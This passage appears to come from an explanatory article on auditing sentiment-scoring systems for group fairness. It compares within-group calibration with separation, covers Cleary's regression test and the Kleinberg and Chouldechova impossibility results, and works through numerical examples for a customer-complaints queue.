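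Published tests of group calibration for sentiment scores seem to be rare, but work on other numerical predictions supplies the method. The auditor sorts texts into bins by score and calculates, for each group in each bin:

- Calibration error = average of (Y − S)

*Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) uses this measure with equal-width bins. For groups, *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) uses the expected calibration error, which combines the sizes of the errors across all score values.

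Subtracting the score from the rating matters because the groups' average scores may differ within a bin. Suppose that in the bin from 0.6 to 0.8, group A's scores and ratings both average 0.66, while group B's scores average 0.74 and its ratings 0.71. The system scores group B's texts 0.03 too high on average, but an auditor who compared only the ratings would conclude that they deserve higher scores than group A's.

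An auditor needs many texts to detect a small gap. If ratings within a bin have a standard deviation of 0.15, the auditor needs about 400 texts per group in that bin to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.03 at the 5% level. With 50 texts per group, the standard error of the estimated gap is 0.03, as large as the gap itself.

The auditor also has to know each author's group, which online data rarely include. Auditors often guess it from names or neighbourhoods instead. According to *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025), no method can guarantee calibration within groups without the true group labels.

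### A regression test from the 1960s

Instead of using bins, an auditor can fit a straight line to the ratings in each group:

- Y = intercept + slope × S

A calibrated score has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 in every group. If two groups' lines are parallel but one is higher, the system under-scores the group with the higher line, relative to the other, by the same amount at every score. If the slopes differ, the bias depends on the score, and comparing intercepts can be misleading. Suppose the average rating Y at score S is Y = S for group A and Y = 0.05 + 0.8 × S for group B. Group B has the higher intercept, but the system under-scores it only at scores below 0.25. At a score of 0.75, group B's average rating is 0.65, so the system over-scores it by 0.10.

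Fitting the lines uses all the texts at once, so it requires fewer texts than binning does. But if the true relationship is curved and the groups have different ranges of scores, the groups' straight lines can differ even though a single curve fits both.

The test comes from research on university admissions. In *Test Bias*, T. Anne Cleary (1966) examined whether Scholastic Aptitude Test (SAT) scores predicted college grades equally well for Black and white students. She called a test biased if "consistent nonzero errors of prediction are made for members of the subgroup". At two of three colleges, the regression lines for the two groups did not differ significantly. At the third, they did, and the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned. Later researchers usually cite the journal version (Cleary, 1968).

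*50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the dispute that followed. Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that Cleary's approach treats the outcome as a perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased measure. College grades may not meet that standard, and annotators' ratings of anger may not either. Thorndike also pointed out a second regression line, which predicts the test score from the outcome. Cleary's line shows whether students with equal scores get equal grades on average, and the second shows whether students with equal grades had equal scores.

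### Two impossibility results for yes-or-no outcomes

The same two comparisons gave conflicting results again for COMPAS, a program that scores US defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Critics replied, also correctly, that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups.

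Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a score can be calibrated within groups and balanced for both classes only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same share of positive cases.

Suppose half of group A's messages are angry, and the system gives angry messages an average probability of 0.70 and calm ones 0.30. The average for the whole group is 0.50, as calibration requires. In group B, 30% of messages are angry. Balance requires the same averages for angry and calm messages as in group A, which gives group B an overall average of 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.42 instead of the 0.30 that calibration requires.

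In general, let p be a group's share of angry messages, x the average score of angry messages and y that of calm ones. Calibration requires p = px + (1 − p)y, or:

- p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y

If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, the equation can hold for both groups only if x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. Requiring the three conditions to hold only approximately doesn't help much, because Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that this is possible only if the data come close to one of the two exceptions. When the shares are equal, a system can always meet the conditions by giving everyone the same score, but then the scores can't be used to tell messages apart.

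Chouldechova's result concerns a score that someone has cut at a threshold. With PPV for the positive predictive value, the share of positive predictions that are right, the error rates satisfy:

- FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV but different values of p, they cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR, except in degenerate cases such as a classifier with no false positives. In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the PPV were 60% and the FNR 40% for both groups, the formula would give false positive rates of 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants.

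Calibration alone does not guarantee equal positive predictive values (PPVs) at a threshold. Among texts classified as positive, one group's scores may lie just above the threshold and the other's far above it. A smaller share of the first group's positive predictions would then be correct, even though the scores are calibrated for both groups.

### The same conflict with continuous scores

del Barrio and colleagues state their incompatibility results for outcomes in general, not only for yes-or-no ones. With normal distributions, the size of the conflict is easy to calculate.

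Suppose true sentiment Y is normally distributed with the same variance in both groups, and a mean of 0.60 in group A and 0.50 in group B. The system cannot read sentiment perfectly. What it extracts from a text is X, the true sentiment plus normally distributed noise that has nothing to do with the group. The reliability r is the share of the variance of X within a group that comes from true sentiment:

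- r = variance of Y / (variance of Y + variance of the noise)

Let r be 0.7, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.84 between X and Y within each group. With μ for the group's mean, the average true sentiment of texts with evidence x is:

- E(Y | X = x, A = a) = r × x + (1 − r) × μ

Because the evidence is noisy, the best estimate lies between the evidence and the group's mean. A score equal to this estimate is calibrated within groups. Now take texts whose true sentiment is y. Their evidence averages y, so their calibrated scores average r × y + (1 − r) × μ, and the difference between the groups is:

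- (1 − r) × (0.60 − 0.50) = 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03

A system can avoid this gap by ignoring the group and pulling every score towards a shared mean of 0.55. Its score is then 0.7 × x + 0.165 for everyone. The table compares the two scores:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Score pulled towards each group's own mean** | | | |
| Average score of texts with true sentiment 0.55 | 0.565 | 0.535 | 0.03 |
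| Average true sentiment of texts scored 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| **Score pulled towards the shared mean** | | | |
| Average score of texts with true sentiment 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Average true sentiment of texts scored 0.55 | 0.565 | 0.535 | 0.03 |

The first score satisfies sufficiency exactly, and the second satisfies separation exactly. A compromise between them violates both criteria, but each by a smaller amount. If the system adds 0.01 to the second score for group A, texts with equal sentiment differ by 0.01 in score across groups, and texts with equal scores differ by 0.02 in average sentiment.

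The gap is 0.01 if r is 0.9, and 0.05 if r is 0.5. It disappears if r is 1, because the group's mean then has no effect on the score, or if the two means are equal. These exceptions correspond to those of Kleinberg and colleagues, with equal means in place of equal shares of positive cases.

The second exception also requires the system to be equally reliable for both groups. *Beyond Scalar Invariance* (Sočan, 2026) derives the general formula for psychological questionnaires, where people with the same total score can have different expected levels of the trait. If reliabilities differ, the gap between the groups changes with the score. Suppose both groups have a mean of 0.50, but reliability (r) is 0.8 for standard English and 0.6 for a dialect that was scarce in the training data. For evidence of 0.90, the best estimates are 0.82 and 0.74. A calibrated system would therefore make the strongest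 feelings in the dialect look milder than those in standard English.

In a questionnaire on resilience that Sočan re-analysed, people with more education scored higher on average, but their totals were slightly less reliable (0.79 versus 0.84). The same total meant the same expected resilience in both groups only at about 33 points out of 40. Sočan notes that this difference between groups can be small if reliability is high and similar across them.

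Testing researchers had found this conflict long before the dispute over COMPAS. Hutchinson and Mitchell describe how Richard Darlington restated the rival criteria in 1971 as correlations, which they believe requires normally distributed variables. With ρ for a correlation:

- Cleary's criterion: ρ(A, S) = ρ(A, Y) / ρ(S, Y)
- No direct effect of the group on the score once Y is known: ρ(A, S) = ρ(A, Y) × ρ(S, Y)

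Suppose group membership correlates with true sentiment at 0.2, and the score correlates with true sentiment at 0.8. Calibration for every group then requires the score to correlate with group membership at 0.25, while treating equal texts equally requires a correlation of 0.16. The two requirements agree only if the score predicts true sentiment perfectly or true sentiment is uncorrelated with group membership.

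### When noise fails the regression test

The score that ignores the group fails Cleary's test because its two regression lines are parallel but 0.03 apart, even though the system scores both groups' texts equally well. Reilly (1973) made the same point about exams in *A Note on Minority Group Test Bias Studies*. Under certain conditions, the lines should have equal slopes but different intercepts even when the test and the outcome are two versions of the same exam.

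An auditor who finds an intercept gap can therefore compare it with (1 − r) times the difference in the groups' average ratings. In the example, noise alone explains a gap of 0.03, but a gap of 0.10 would need another explanation.

Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues (2019), in *High-Stakes Testing Case Study*, used SAT data from 176 colleges and universities to examine how much measurement error contributes to intercept gaps. When they allowed for it, nearly a quarter of the statistically significant gaps were no longer significant. Most of the gaps remained, so measurement error was only part of the explanation.

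Their results also show that the two kinds of comparison can suggest opposite biases. Black students scored nearly a third of a standard deviation lower on the SAT's mathematics section than white students with the same estimated underlying ability. Yet Culpepper and colleagues cite several studies in which test scores predicted that ethnic minorities would perform better than they did. The first finding suggests that the test disadvantaged Black students, and the second that it favoured them.

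### Reporting opinion or ranking messages

The case for calibration is strongest when a company reports average opinion by group. In the example, the calibrated score gives the correct averages of 0.60 and 0.50. The score that ignores the group gives 0.585 and 0.515, so the company would report a gap of 0.07 instead of 0.10 and underestimate how much worse group B's experience was.

Someone who needs only the averages can instead report X without pulling it towards any mean. Its averages are also 0.60 and 0.50, and texts with the same true sentiment get the same average score in both groups, but its errors on individual texts are larger. If true sentiment has a standard deviation of 0.20, the root mean squared error is 0.13 for X and 0.11 for the calibrated score. X is not calibrated, because its highest scores are too high and its lowest too low. It meets only the weaker condition of multiaccuracy,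 which requires the average error in each group to be about zero.

Calibration also lasts only as long as the sentiment within each group stays the same. If group B's average sentiment rises from 0.50 to 0.60 and the system still pulls scores towards 0.50, the average score rises only to 0.57. A company that tracks opinion over time would miss 30% of the improvement until it recalibrated the system.

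When a system ranks individual messages, the argument for separation is that customers shouldn't wait longer just because other members of their group tend to be calmer. If the scores in the example measured anger, a calibrated system would score customers from group B an average of 0.03 lower than equally angry customers from group A, and so would tend to place them later in the queue. Kleinberg and colleagues make a similar argument for balance, noting that people in the higher-scoring group have done nothing to warrant their higher scores.

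This can happen even if the system isn't given anyone's group. Becker and colleagues note that ordinary training often produces sufficiency by itself, especially if the inputs reveal the group. In text, names and dialect can reveal it. A score that used these clues as in the example would also differ by 0.03 between the two texts in a counterfactual pair, as much as the largest average shifts that Kiritchenko and Mohammad counted as bias.

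Defenders of calibration reply that staff never see true anger and can act only on the score. If messages scored 0.70 are angrier on average in one group than in the other, staff who know the customer's group have a reason to treat equal scores differently. Becker and colleagues consider sufficiency especially important when the decision-maker sees both the score and the group. Ignoring the group also makes the queue slightly worse at putting the angriest customers first.

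But a calibrated score can still fail to distinguish between members of a group. Becker and colleagues warn that a system can give high- and low-risk members of a group the same intermediate score without violating sufficiency. Suppose a system cannot interpret a dialect at all and gives every message in it 0.50, the average rating for that group. The score is perfectly calibrated and the group's average is correct, so a report on overall opinion would be unaffected. But in a queue ordered by score, furious and contented speakers of the dialect would wait equally long.

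Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, argue that the right criterion depends on the situation, including whether the true values are available, whether they differ between groups and what consequences mistakes have. For a complaints queue, separation is the better choice if staff see only the score, because unequal treatment harms the customers, while the company loses only a little accuracy. If staff also see names or hear voices, they may bring back the group difference themselves, and it may be larger than 0.03.
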